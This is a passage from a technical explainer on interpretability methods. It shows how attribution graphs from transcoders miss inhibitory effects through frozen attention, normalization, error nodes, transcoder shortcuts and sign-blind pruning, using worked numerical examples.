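Ameisen and colleagues found that frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts, because the important step was determining where to attend. Even when a graph seems informative, a node with little influence in the graph may matter through its effect on attention. For example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer in the graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" acronym, and they suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns.

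The graphs for the multilingual prompts about the opposite of "small" have a clearer gap. They have edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and features for antonyms are active at the final position. The antonym features presumably turn "small" into "large", but the graphs don't show how. Anthropic's researchers suspected that these features change where certain heads attend, and marked the step with a dotted line because the method couldn't trace it.

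*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later examined the French version, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand". It found that a limited set of attention heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side of those heads made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and synonyms such as "faible".

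The hidden effect here is mostly excitation, since the "opposite" features help the model produce "grand". They may also keep it from repeating "petit", but showing that would require a rise in the logit for "petit", not just in its probability.

Another case shows how misleading an experiment can be if it also freezes attention. In one conversation, Haiku began to comply with a harmful request, but after finishing a sentence it wrote "However" and declined. The graph for "However" shows features for harmful requests combining with "new sentence" features to promote the word. Inhibition is also visible in the graph, where one group of refusal features lowers the logit for "However" and promotes "I", the usual start of a refusal.

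When the researchers set the "new sentence" features to zero with attention patterns frozen, the model mostly stopped producing "However" and refused directly. This fits the graph, because removing the support for "However" leaves the refusal features promoting "I". When they repeated this with attention patterns free to change, the model kept complying.

The unfrozen experiment suggests that Haiku's refusal itself depends on the "new sentence" features, through attention, whereas the frozen experiment alone would have suggested that they affect how Haiku words it. The unfrozen experiment doesn't show whether the features draw attention toward the harmful request or away from the text that the model was continuing. Only drawing attention away from that text would be inhibition of the kind in the worked example.

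Ameisen and colleagues likewise kept attention patterns fixed in their interventions, to match how they had built the graphs. Such an intervention can confirm an edge, but it can't reveal an inhibitor that works by changing attention patterns.

### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

The score a head gives to a position, before the softmax, depends on the residual stream at two places: the query position, which the head attends from, and the key position, which it might attend to. Kamath and colleagues break this score into contributions from pairs of features, which they call QK attributions. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, a bias and an error:

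$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the activations at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the directions the features write in. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the score is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$. It is bilinear, meaning linear in each position's stream when the other is fixed, so it can be multiplied out:

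$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j \big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

The terms add up exactly to the score. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains for a similar expansion, the factor in parentheses depends only on the model's weights, and the activations scale it on each prompt. Activations are never negative, so each pair's term takes the sign of this factor. For example, if the query feature's activation is 3, the key feature's is 2, and the factor is −0.5, the pair lowers the score by 3. The ratio of the head's attention on that position to its attention on any other position is then about a twentieth of what it would be without the pair.

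Architectural details such as rotary position embeddings, which many models use, can complicate the calculation. These embeddings make the transformation depend on the tokens' positions, so the score also reflects position information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues expect the approach to extend to the common variants of attention.

A standard test is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The earlier graph shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but not why the model attended to that token. QK attributions trace the attention to features for names and, more specifically, for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

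They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to "Sally" in its place. If so, the earlier head normally prevents the later ones from attending there, which is another kind of inhibition that a graph with frozen patterns omits.

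### Why negative terms are hard to find

A negative term lowers one position's score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. In the worked example, subtracting ln 3 from A's score would have the same effect as adding it to B's. If a feature subtracts the same amount from every position's score, the attention pattern doesn't change. Either a negative term at A or a positive term at another position can therefore inhibit an input from A.

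Multiple-choice questions are a good example of the second possibility. On a question about the year World War II ended, Haiku attends to the option that carries "correct answer" features. The options compete for attention from the same heads, so a stronger "correct answer" signal on one option takes attention from the others without any negative term. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features on the right option, and in some cases also added them to a wrong one. The model's answer changed, which supports their account of the mechanism. But because they always weakened the features on the right option, the results don't show how much effect competition alone can have.

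Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it didn't attend to others. Their method computes the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so someone has to look for them by hand.

If 200 features are active at each of two positions, a single head has 40,000 feature pairs to inspect for those positions alone. Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that the number of pairs grows quadratically, and that studying one head's scores could mislead because a behavior may be spread over several heads.

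Summarizing the terms in words is also difficult. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules in which one query feature and one key feature together make an attention feature fire. Such a rule fails when the attention feature's activation depends on the balance of positive and negative pairs at each position, and the paper leaves describing those cases to future work.

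### Which heads carry an edge

QK attributions explain a head's attention, but an inhibitory effect on attention matters only if the head was carrying something. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, a quantity they call its head loading. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

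$$a_s\, a_t \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two features' vectors, $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV circuit, and $A_h$ is its attention weight. Only the factor in parentheses can be negative, so a negative loading means that the head carries inhibition.

Moving attention away from a source inhibits the target if the source's loading is positive and releases it if the loading is negative. The second case resembles the double inhibition described earlier, except that one of the two steps takes place in the attention pattern. Either result could be reversed if the head moves its attention to a position with an even stronger effect.

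The loading also includes the target's activation, $a_t$, as a factor, so if inhibition has silenced the target, every loading into it is zero. Head loadings therefore miss silent features, as the default graph does.

Calculating loadings for a transcoder graph is impractical, even with cross-layer transcoders, because an edge may pass through heads in several layers. With ten heads per layer, an edge spanning five layers can follow about 161,000 (11⁵) combinations of heads and residual steps, not counting the positions in between.

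Kamath and colleagues avoid it by using sparse autoencoders here instead of transcoders. They train one on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so at most one head lies on any route. They also tried training features on the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

The method gives up linearity because an edge between two residual-stream features may pass through an MLP, where its weight is only a local estimate. A negative edge of this kind estimates how the target would respond to a small change in the source on this prompt. It isn't an exact share of the target's pre-activation, and it may not hold for a change as large as removing the source. The method makes inhibition through attention easier to find, but its evidence for inhibition through MLPs is less certain.

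### Heads that respond to a mismatch

In the best example of opposing terms, Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the stated color is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the color of a banana and compares it with the stated one.

In the yellow case, the answer depends on a feature for plausible properties of things, and in the red case, on a feature for discordant statements. Each feature is active only on its own prompt. Both get strong input from the "banana" token, much of it from generic noun features, so these inputs don't explain why one feature fires and not the other.

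The yellow and red cases differ in which attention heads carry the input, with the "concordance heads" carrying it in the yellow case and the "discordance heads" in the red case. The same pairs of features have opposite effects on the two groups.

| Pair of features | Attention score of concordance heads | Attention score of discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" with "banana" | Raised | Lowered |
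| "Red" with "banana" | Lowered | Raised |

On the yellow prompt, a default transcoder graph does not show the inhibition of the discordance heads, for two reasons. The negative terms act on a frozen attention pattern, and the feature that those heads would have activated is inactive, so it has no node. Comparing the two prompts revealed the inhibition, as it did for the "can't answer" features.

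Arithmetic produces the same pattern. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 is changed to a 6. A query feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score when it interacts with the feature for 5, and does the reverse when it interacts with the feature for 6.

Kamath and colleagues tested the banana circuit by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". These effects required only moderate changes to the features and are strong evidence that the heads' QK circuits matter.

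It is weaker evidence for the negative terms in particular. Adding "red" excites the discordance heads directly, so their attention could have risen even if "yellow" did not inhibit them. Weakening "yellow" for the discordance heads alone would test whether it does. If their attention to "banana" rose, "yellow" must have been inhibiting it.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the weights of GPT-2's attention heads into simpler units. On the text "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", removing a single query unit from one head shifted its attention sharply to the first token, changing one attention weight by 0.775. The unit had apparently been keeping the head's attention off that token. This was the clearest response among 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and unit pair, so it shows that one unit can have this effect but doesn't establish that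 the effect is common.

### Replacing or simplifying attention

Several newer methods also explain attention, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) still describes it as outside what CLT graphs explain. For example, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. They use Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which splits a layer's heads into smaller units that each have an understandable role.

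Neuronpedia's graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B combine Lorsa with transcoders. Lin and colleagues explain that selecting a Lorsa node shows the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, both individually and in pairs. The explanation can therefore include features that act on attention. But Lorsa units are sparsely active, so a unit silenced by inhibition presumably gets no node, just like a silent transcoder feature.

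Another option is to train the model to attend to fewer positions. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to each connection between positions and trained GPT-2 to close as many gates as possible without predicting text noticeably worse. Only 0.22% of the connections stayed open. They then trained CLTs on both models and found that, on average, 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs accounted for 90% of an edge in the sparse model's attribution graph than in the original's.

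On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the connection between the "large" features and the "small" logit, compared with more than forty in the original model. With so few heads, Draye and colleagues could trace which features influenced each head's queries and keys. The "opposite" features mainly affected the keys, whereas the ones Kamath and colleagues weakened in Haiku were on the query side. The two models may therefore solve the task somewhat differently.

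Closing most gates doesn't remove the competition between positions. The gate multiplies an attention weight after the softmax, so a closed position contributes nothing to the head's output, but its score still counts in the softmax. In the worked example, position B already contributes nothing, so closing its gate would leave the head's contribution at +1. A feature that raised B's score further could still lower that contribution, and a search for inhibitors that considered only open connections would miss it. The graph also describes the retrained model, and retraining could have removed some of the inhibition that the original model relied on.

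The method that deals with competition most directly, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use a replacement model. It starts from a head that attends to a particular position and identifies which signals from earlier components caused that attention. It ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one at a time, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. It recomputes the softmax over all positions at every step, so a signal counts if it raises the chosen position's score relative to the other positions' scores, including by lowering them.

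In the worked example, this procedure could show that the feature that adds ln 3 is a cause of the head's attention to B. To recognize the feature as an inhibitor, one would also have to notice that the head would otherwise have carried more from A. The trace might also miss the feature, because it starts at components that directly affect a chosen logit and works backward through the attention it finds. If inhibition has left a head with nothing useful to carry, the trace might never reach that head.

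The nodes in these traces are whole heads and MLPs, and the labels describe the signals between them. By Franco and colleagues' test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead starts by searching a head's query–key space for small subspaces that correspond to recognizable properties, then attributes attention scores to those subspaces.

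### Inhibition by division

Frozen denominators hide a blunter form of inhibition. Suppose the residual stream at some position has two dimensions and a value of (3, 0). Its length is 3, so dividing by the length gives (1, 0), and a target that reads only the first coordinate receives 1.0. Now a feature writes (0, 4), which changes the stream to (3, 4). Its length is now 5:

$$\frac{(3,0)}{3} = (1,\,0), \qquad \frac{(3,4)}{5} = (0.6,\,0.8)$$

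The feature has lowered the target's input from 1.0 to 0.6 without writing to the coordinate the target reads. The graph freezes the denominator at 5, so the feature's edge is the dot product of (0, 4)/5 with (1, 0), which is zero. Whatever wrote the 3 has an edge of 0.6, and the graph doesn't show that this edge would have been 1.0 without the feature. If the target's threshold were 0.8, the feature would have kept the target from activating.

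Actual models divide by the root mean square of the coordinates, or subtract the mean and then divide by the standard deviation. The root mean square is the length times a constant, so the target would still lose 40%.

This inhibition scales everything that components read from that position by the same factor, including inhibitory inputs, so it can't single out a target the way attention can. A feature also needs a large output to have much effect. If the feature wrote (0, 1) instead of (0, 4), the target would fall only to about 0.95. Most features probably inhibit little in this way individually, but their combined effect can be large.

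### Drowning out old information

In many models the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer model and cite Heimersheim and Turner, who found it earlier in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that the growth makes room for new information. A layer could delete an old vector by writing its negative, but it can also write something larger and let normalization shrink the old vector's share.

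An attribution graph has inhibitory edges for deleting old information but not for drowning it out. In the two-dimensional example, a feature that deleted the old information by writing (−3, 0) would have a negative edge to every feature that responds positively to the first coordinate. A feature that drowned it out by writing a large vector in the second coordinate would have no edge to any of those features. The old information's edges would still get weaker in later layers, because the graph uses the true denominators, but the graph wouldn't attribute the weakening to anything.

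If the norm of the residual stream doubles over ten layers, normalization halves the influence of a vector written once at the start, so the model has to keep writing the information to preserve it. The graph includes the positive edges that preserve the information but not the inhibition they compensate for.

Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that the missing denominators are why the local replacement model often mispredicts the size of a perturbation's effect even when the predicted direction is about right.

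### Neurons that work through the denominator

Some neurons seem to specialize in this kind of inhibition. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layers of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons write mostly in directions nearly orthogonal to the unembedding vectors, so they have little direct effect on any logit. They still change the output because they increase the norm of the residual stream, which makes the final normalization scale everything else down.

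Scaling down the stream shrinks the differences between logits, which makes the model less confident but keeps the tokens in the same order. If the top token's logit leads that of its only serious competitor by 5, the top token has a probability of 99.3%. Multiplying the stream by 0.6, as in the two-dimensional example, cuts the lead to 3 and the probability to 95.3%.

The late-layer features that lower the logit for "Austin" or "rabbit" may act similarly, but they have strong negative edges to the token they suppress. A feature that behaved like an entropy neuron would have edges near zero to all the logits. Targeting the difference between two logits helps with other problems of this kind, but it wouldn't reveal this feature's effect, because the frozen denominator hides the change in the difference too.

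Comparing models with and without normalization has given good evidence that these neurons work through it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run without their normalization layers. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest confidence neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalization, ablating the neurons changed neither entropy nor loss.

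Removing normalization from the model would also leave no denominators to freeze in its attribution graph. But the confidence neurons have no measurable effect in such a model, so its graph couldn't show how they restrain the original model.

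## Error nodes and shortcuts in the replacement model

Frozen attention and normalization would hide some inhibition even if the transcoder were perfect. Real transcoders also miss part of each MLP's output. This part goes into error nodes, and inhibition that comes from an error node can't be traced to its cause. Transcoders can also compute the same output in a different way from the model, so the graph may omit an inhibitor that the model uses or include one that the model doesn't have.

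### Negative edges without a cause

Error nodes can inhibit other nodes, but because they have no incoming edges, they "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it.

Suppose feature A excites an inhibitor, B, which lowers feature C's pre-activation by 1.6. If the transcoder never learned a feature for B, B's output becomes part of the error. The graph then has an edge of −1.6 from an error node to C, but no edge from A to that node. A reader can tell that something inhibited C, but not what it was or what activated it.

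If A instead inhibits a component that the transcoder missed, the graph may have no negative edge. Suppose the missed component would add 3 to C, and A's inhibition reduces this to 1. The graph then has only a +1 edge from the error node to C, which looks like weak excitation.

A negative edge from an error node doesn't always mean that the model inhibited anything, because a transcoder can overshoot. Suppose an MLP adds 3 to C's pre-activation. Some of its neurons might add 5 while others subtract 2, and the transcoder might have learned only the positive part. Or every neuron's contribution might be positive, and the transcoder's features might add 5 instead of 3. In both cases the graph shows +5 from features and −2 from the error node, but the model contains inhibition only in the first.

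In their Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues merge the error nodes from all layers into one node per token position. This makes the graph easier to view, but if the merged edge is the sum of the original ones, opposite signs cancel. Errors that contribute −3.0 at one layer and +2.6 at another would leave an edge of −0.4, so a strong inhibitory input would look weak. The merged node also doesn't show which layer's MLP to examine for the missing inhibitor.

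### How much the transcoders miss

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLTs have a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained smaller CLTs, with about 1.2 million features each, on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. These left 27% to 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, depending on the training method.

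If 27% of the variance is unexplained, the typical error vector is about half as long as the variation the CLT was supposed to reproduce, because variance is a squared quantity (√0.27 ≈ 0.52). An error that long could easily include a strong negative input to some feature.

The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained share rose from 5–12% in the first few layers to over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Lindsey and colleagues typically found the more abstract features in the middle of their graphs. If the same is true of Qwen3, the errors are largest in the layers where one would look for inhibition between concepts.

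Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much these errors matter for the output. Both scores start from the share of a target's total absolute input that comes from nodes other than error nodes:

$$f_t = \frac{\sum_{s\,\notin\,\text{errors}} |A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s} |A_{s\to t}|}$$

The completeness score is the average of $f_t$ over the features and the output logit, weighted by each node's influence on that logit. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the logit entirely through features. A path that starts at an error node does not count toward this score, even if the rest of the path is well explained.

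Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length. If every node gets a share $f$ of its input from non-error nodes, a path of $n$ steps keeps about $f^n$ of its strength. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. With those lengths, the completeness scores above would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual values.

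Shorter paths are easier to read, but a CLT also shortens a path when it skips a step that the model takes. A high replacement score is therefore not evidence that the graph shows the steps the model takes.

The scores also ignore signs, so they don't measure how much inhibition is hidden in the error nodes. Averaged over 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs had completeness scores of 0.89 to 0.90 and replacement scores of 0.58 to 0.62, so about 40% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. The CLT with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

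Scores from prompts of different lengths may not be comparable either. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which uses a different kind of feature, both scores rose with conversation length, for reasons that are still unclear.

Averages can hide prompts on which the method fails. On one deliberately obfuscated request, almost all the nodes at the obfuscated tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes prevent researchers from tracing important circuits in many cases.

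### The Copenhagen example

Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, it can replace a computation that the model does in several steps. Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The per-layer graph has a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapses them all into features at layer 1.

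The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model also works this way, the CLT has reproduced its activity through a different mechanism.

Collapsing the chain still has real advantages. A reader has fewer features to interpret and doesn't have to group near-identical ones by hand.

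It also reduces what Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking", where one missing feature in a series makes it impossible to trace the path further back. At the per-layer completeness of 0.78, a seven-step path would keep only about 18% of its strength. If a long chain of amplification leads to an inhibitor and the chain is broken, the graph still shows the negative edge but not what started the chain.

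Collapsing an amplification chain is relatively safe because every feature in it represents the same thing. Skipping a feature with a different role is more serious.

### When the skipped step is an inhibitor

Suppose again that A excites B and B suppresses C, all at the same token position. A has an activation of 4 and adds 2 to B, which has a threshold of 1 and no other input, so B fires at 2. Each unit of B's activation subtracts 0.8 from C, so B subtracts 1.6 in total.

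A CLT could reproduce this without a feature for B if A's decoder for B's layer wrote a vector that subtracts 0.4 from C per unit of A. C would still lose 1.6, with no error left over. But the graph would show A inhibiting C directly, when in the model A inhibits C only by exciting B.

This is an inference from how CLTs work. The published examples of skipped steps involve excitation, and no study appears to have demonstrated the inhibitory version.

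On the prompt where A's activation is 4, the shortcut's only problem is the missing step, but it also gives wrong predictions on other prompts. If A's activation is 1, B receives 0.5, stays below its threshold and has no effect on C, but the shortcut would still subtract 0.4. The error node would have to add 0.4 back to keep the totals correct, so the graph would show an inhibitory edge and a compensating excitatory edge that correspond to nothing in the model.

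The shortcut could also hide double inhibition. If another feature, D, silences B, then C gets back the 1.6 that B was subtracting. A CLT without a feature for B could reproduce this by having D add 1.6 to C. The graph would then show D exciting C, with no sign that D had removed an inhibitor.

Pinning B in the graph or comparing two prompts can only recover features that the transcoder has learned. These methods would work if B's feature were inactive, but here the transcoder has no feature for B.

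A CLT can skip only some steps. Its features write only to MLP outputs at their own token position, and they can use only the information available there at their own layer. If B depends on something that attention brings in after A's layer, A can't reliably stand in for B. However, Lindsey and colleagues often found that attention moved the relevant information in early layers and that much of the remaining computation took place at the final position, which gives a CLT many opportunities for shortcuts.

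### Whether training rewards shortcuts

Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that common sparsity penalties can encourage CLTs to skip steps. Activating another feature adds much more to the penalty than writing to one more layer from a feature that is already active. This is because Anthropic's penalty concatenates a feature's decoder vectors before measuring their length. A feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 is penalized for a length of about 1.41, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. Two equally active features with one such vector each would be penalized for a total length of 2. The penalty's hyperbolic tangent makes the difference larger for strongly active features, because it caps the penalty on each one.

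They demonstrated the problem on a small network they built by hand, so they knew its true mechanism. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's answer directly. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network, so a graph that omits this connection is wrong.

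This proves that a CLT can learn a shortcut, but the toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and a language model would need a far larger lookup table. The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number throughout. One would expect this if early features were replacing computation that the model does in later layers.

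Zhuo and colleagues found a milder pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. Their CLT averages 10 active features per layer, but the number can vary between layers. Layer 3 had 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. But most layers from 10 to 22 had 12 to 14, so the CLT had not moved most of its computation to the early layers.

The shortage of features in the last layers could distort inhibition there. In Haiku, late features often lower the logit of the most likely answer, as in the "Austin" example. If a CLT averages less than one active feature per token in the final layer, much of that layer's inhibition has to come from earlier features or from the error node. A negative edge to the logit might then start many layers before the layer where the model suppresses that logit.

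### Inhibition that the model doesn't have

Per-layer transcoders are a useful comparison, but they can also get the mechanism wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained them on a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. With random training data, the transcoder recovered the right mechanism. Olah then changed the data so that about 5% of it was a single repeated example, in which the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0.

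The transcoder learned a feature for the repeated example, although the network processes that example like any other. This made the activity sparser, because one feature could fire in place of three. The features for the three separate inputs changed direction so that they no longer fired on the repeated example.

Olah doesn't discuss the result in terms of inhibition, but the result implies some. The feature for the first input fires when only that input is 1, but not when the second and third inputs are also 1, so its weights on those two inputs must sum to less than zero. On an example where all three inputs are positive and the feature still fires, a graph would have a negative edge to it from at least one of the other two. The network itself has no such inhibition because it handles each input independently.

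Olah argues that transcoders can diverge only so far from the model, because each one has to match the model's activity after a single nonlinear step. This limit is probably looser for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which also have to match every layer's output but can compute it from information several layers earlier.

Real per-layer transcoders show signs of the same problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined how MLPs and transcoders respond to small changes in their input. Transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron tended to respond as the MLP did, but the responses of other features were a poor match for the MLP's. These other features can help reconstruct the MLP's output on ordinary text and still respond to the wrong inputs, which could give their incoming edges the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

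When a CLT graph has a direct negative edge and a per-layer graph of the same prompt has an extra feature between the two nodes, researchers can test that feature, but the disagreement doesn't settle which graph is right. In Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests, the two kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the effects about equally well.

One possible remedy is to train transcoders to match the MLP's response to small changes in input, as well as its output. When Olah added a penalty for differences in response, the feature for the repeated example disappeared. The features for the three separate inputs remained slightly rotated, however, so some of the false inhibition may have remained too.

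The same penalty might discourage CLTs from skipping inhibitors. If A writes B's output directly, the CLT's reconstruction of B's layer no longer responds to changes in that layer's input, but the real MLP still does, and this difference would increase the penalty. Olah tested the idea only on the toy network and warns that an exact match may be undesirable in a real model. When neurons each help represent many concepts, some of an MLP's responses are side effects of that sharing, and a transcoder shouldn't reproduce them.

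## How pruning treats inhibitory paths

An inhibitory effect that the transcoders capture correctly may still be missing from the graph a researcher reads, because pruning removes most of the graph first. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Pruning ranks nodes and edges by a score that ignores signs.

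### The influence score

The algorithm starts from a matrix of edge weights with one row for each target and one column for each source. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, then divides each row by its total so that the inputs to each node sum to one:

$$\hat{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}$$

If a feature receives +8 from one source and −2 from another, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as if the second source had contributed +2.

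The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Squaring the matrix gives the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, cubing it gives the three-step paths, and so on. Adding these up gives the total strength of all paths:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The series always ends, because the graph has no loops. A node's influence is then its path strength to each logit node $k$, weighted by that token's probability $p_k$:

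$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{k} p_k\, B_{ks}$$

Ameisen and colleagues' written definition is a better guide for implementation than their printed pseudocode, which appears to multiply $B$ by the probabilities on the wrong side. That would select the logit nodes' columns instead of their rows. Logit nodes have no outgoing edges, so those columns contain only zeros, and every node would get an influence of zero.

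Pruning then takes two steps. The first sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones, up to about 80% of the total influence. The second recomputes the shares among the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, or by the token's probability if the target is a logit node. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to about 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

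An inhibitor of an influential feature can have as high an influence score as any node that excites that feature. If it supplies 40% of the absolute input to a feature with an influence of 0.5, its own influence is at least 0.2, which would probably rank it among the most influential nodes in a real graph. Weaker inhibitors are more likely to be pruned.

### An inhibitor below the threshold

In an invented graph, a logit receives +5 from a node E and +5 from a feature T. T receives +8 from E and −2 from an inhibitor Q. With no biases, T's activation is 6 and the logit is 10.

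E and T each supply half of the logit's input, so T has an influence of 0.5. Q supplies a fifth of T's absolute input, so Q has an influence of 0.1. E has an influence of 0.9, with 0.5 from its direct edge to the logit and 0.4 through T.

| Node | Influence using absolute values | Influence with negative weights set to zero | Effect of removing the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 1.0 | The logit falls from 10 to 0 |
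| T | 0.5 | 0.5 | The logit falls from 10 to 5 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0 | The logit rises from 10 to about 11.7 |

Removing Q lets T fire at 8 instead of 6, and T's contribution to the logit grows in proportion, from 5 to about 6.7.

The influences add up to 1.5, and E and T account for 93% of the total. The rule in Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total stays within the threshold, so a 95% threshold removes Q. Hanna and Ameisen describe a slightly looser rule, which keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold. This rule would keep Q at 95%, but both rules remove it at the default of 80%. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the two rules differ by about one node.

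After Q is pruned, a graph that still includes T shows it with a single input of +8, although T's activation is 6. A reader could notice the discrepancy by adding up T's input edges, but couldn't tell what caused it.

### Setting negative weights to zero

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In the example, this gives Q an influence of zero, so no useful threshold would keep it.

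The alternative also removes credit for any effect that passes through an inhibitor. A feature that excites Q and does nothing else would score zero. So would a feature whose only route to the output has two negative edges in a row, even though that route promotes the answer. For example, Haiku's English-quote features get full credit with absolute values for weakening the features that work against an English answer, but would get none under the alternative.

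*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how image models recognize abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. Its method gives the concept's logit a credit of 1, then passes credit backward along positive edges only, in proportion to their weights. In the example above, T would receive 0.5, E would receive 1.0, and the search would never reach Q.

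This suits their question of whether features for concrete things like fire support the abstract concept. But their circuits can't show what counts against a concept. If a smiling mouth in an icon lowered the score for "angry", the feature for the mouth would get no credit for that.

Ding and colleagues also point out that the total credit in the graph can exceed 1, because the same credit counts again at every step back from the logit. The influence score has the same property. In the example, the path from E through T counts toward both nodes, so the influences add up to 1.5. A threshold of 80% therefore doesn't mean the remaining nodes account for 80% of the logit.

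### Many small inhibitors

Pruning is most likely to remove inhibition when it is spread across many sources. Suppose an output node receives one input of +11 and a hundred inputs of −0.1 each, which sum to 1. Their absolute values sum to 21, so the excitatory source has an influence of 0.52 and each inhibitory source has an influence of less than 0.005.

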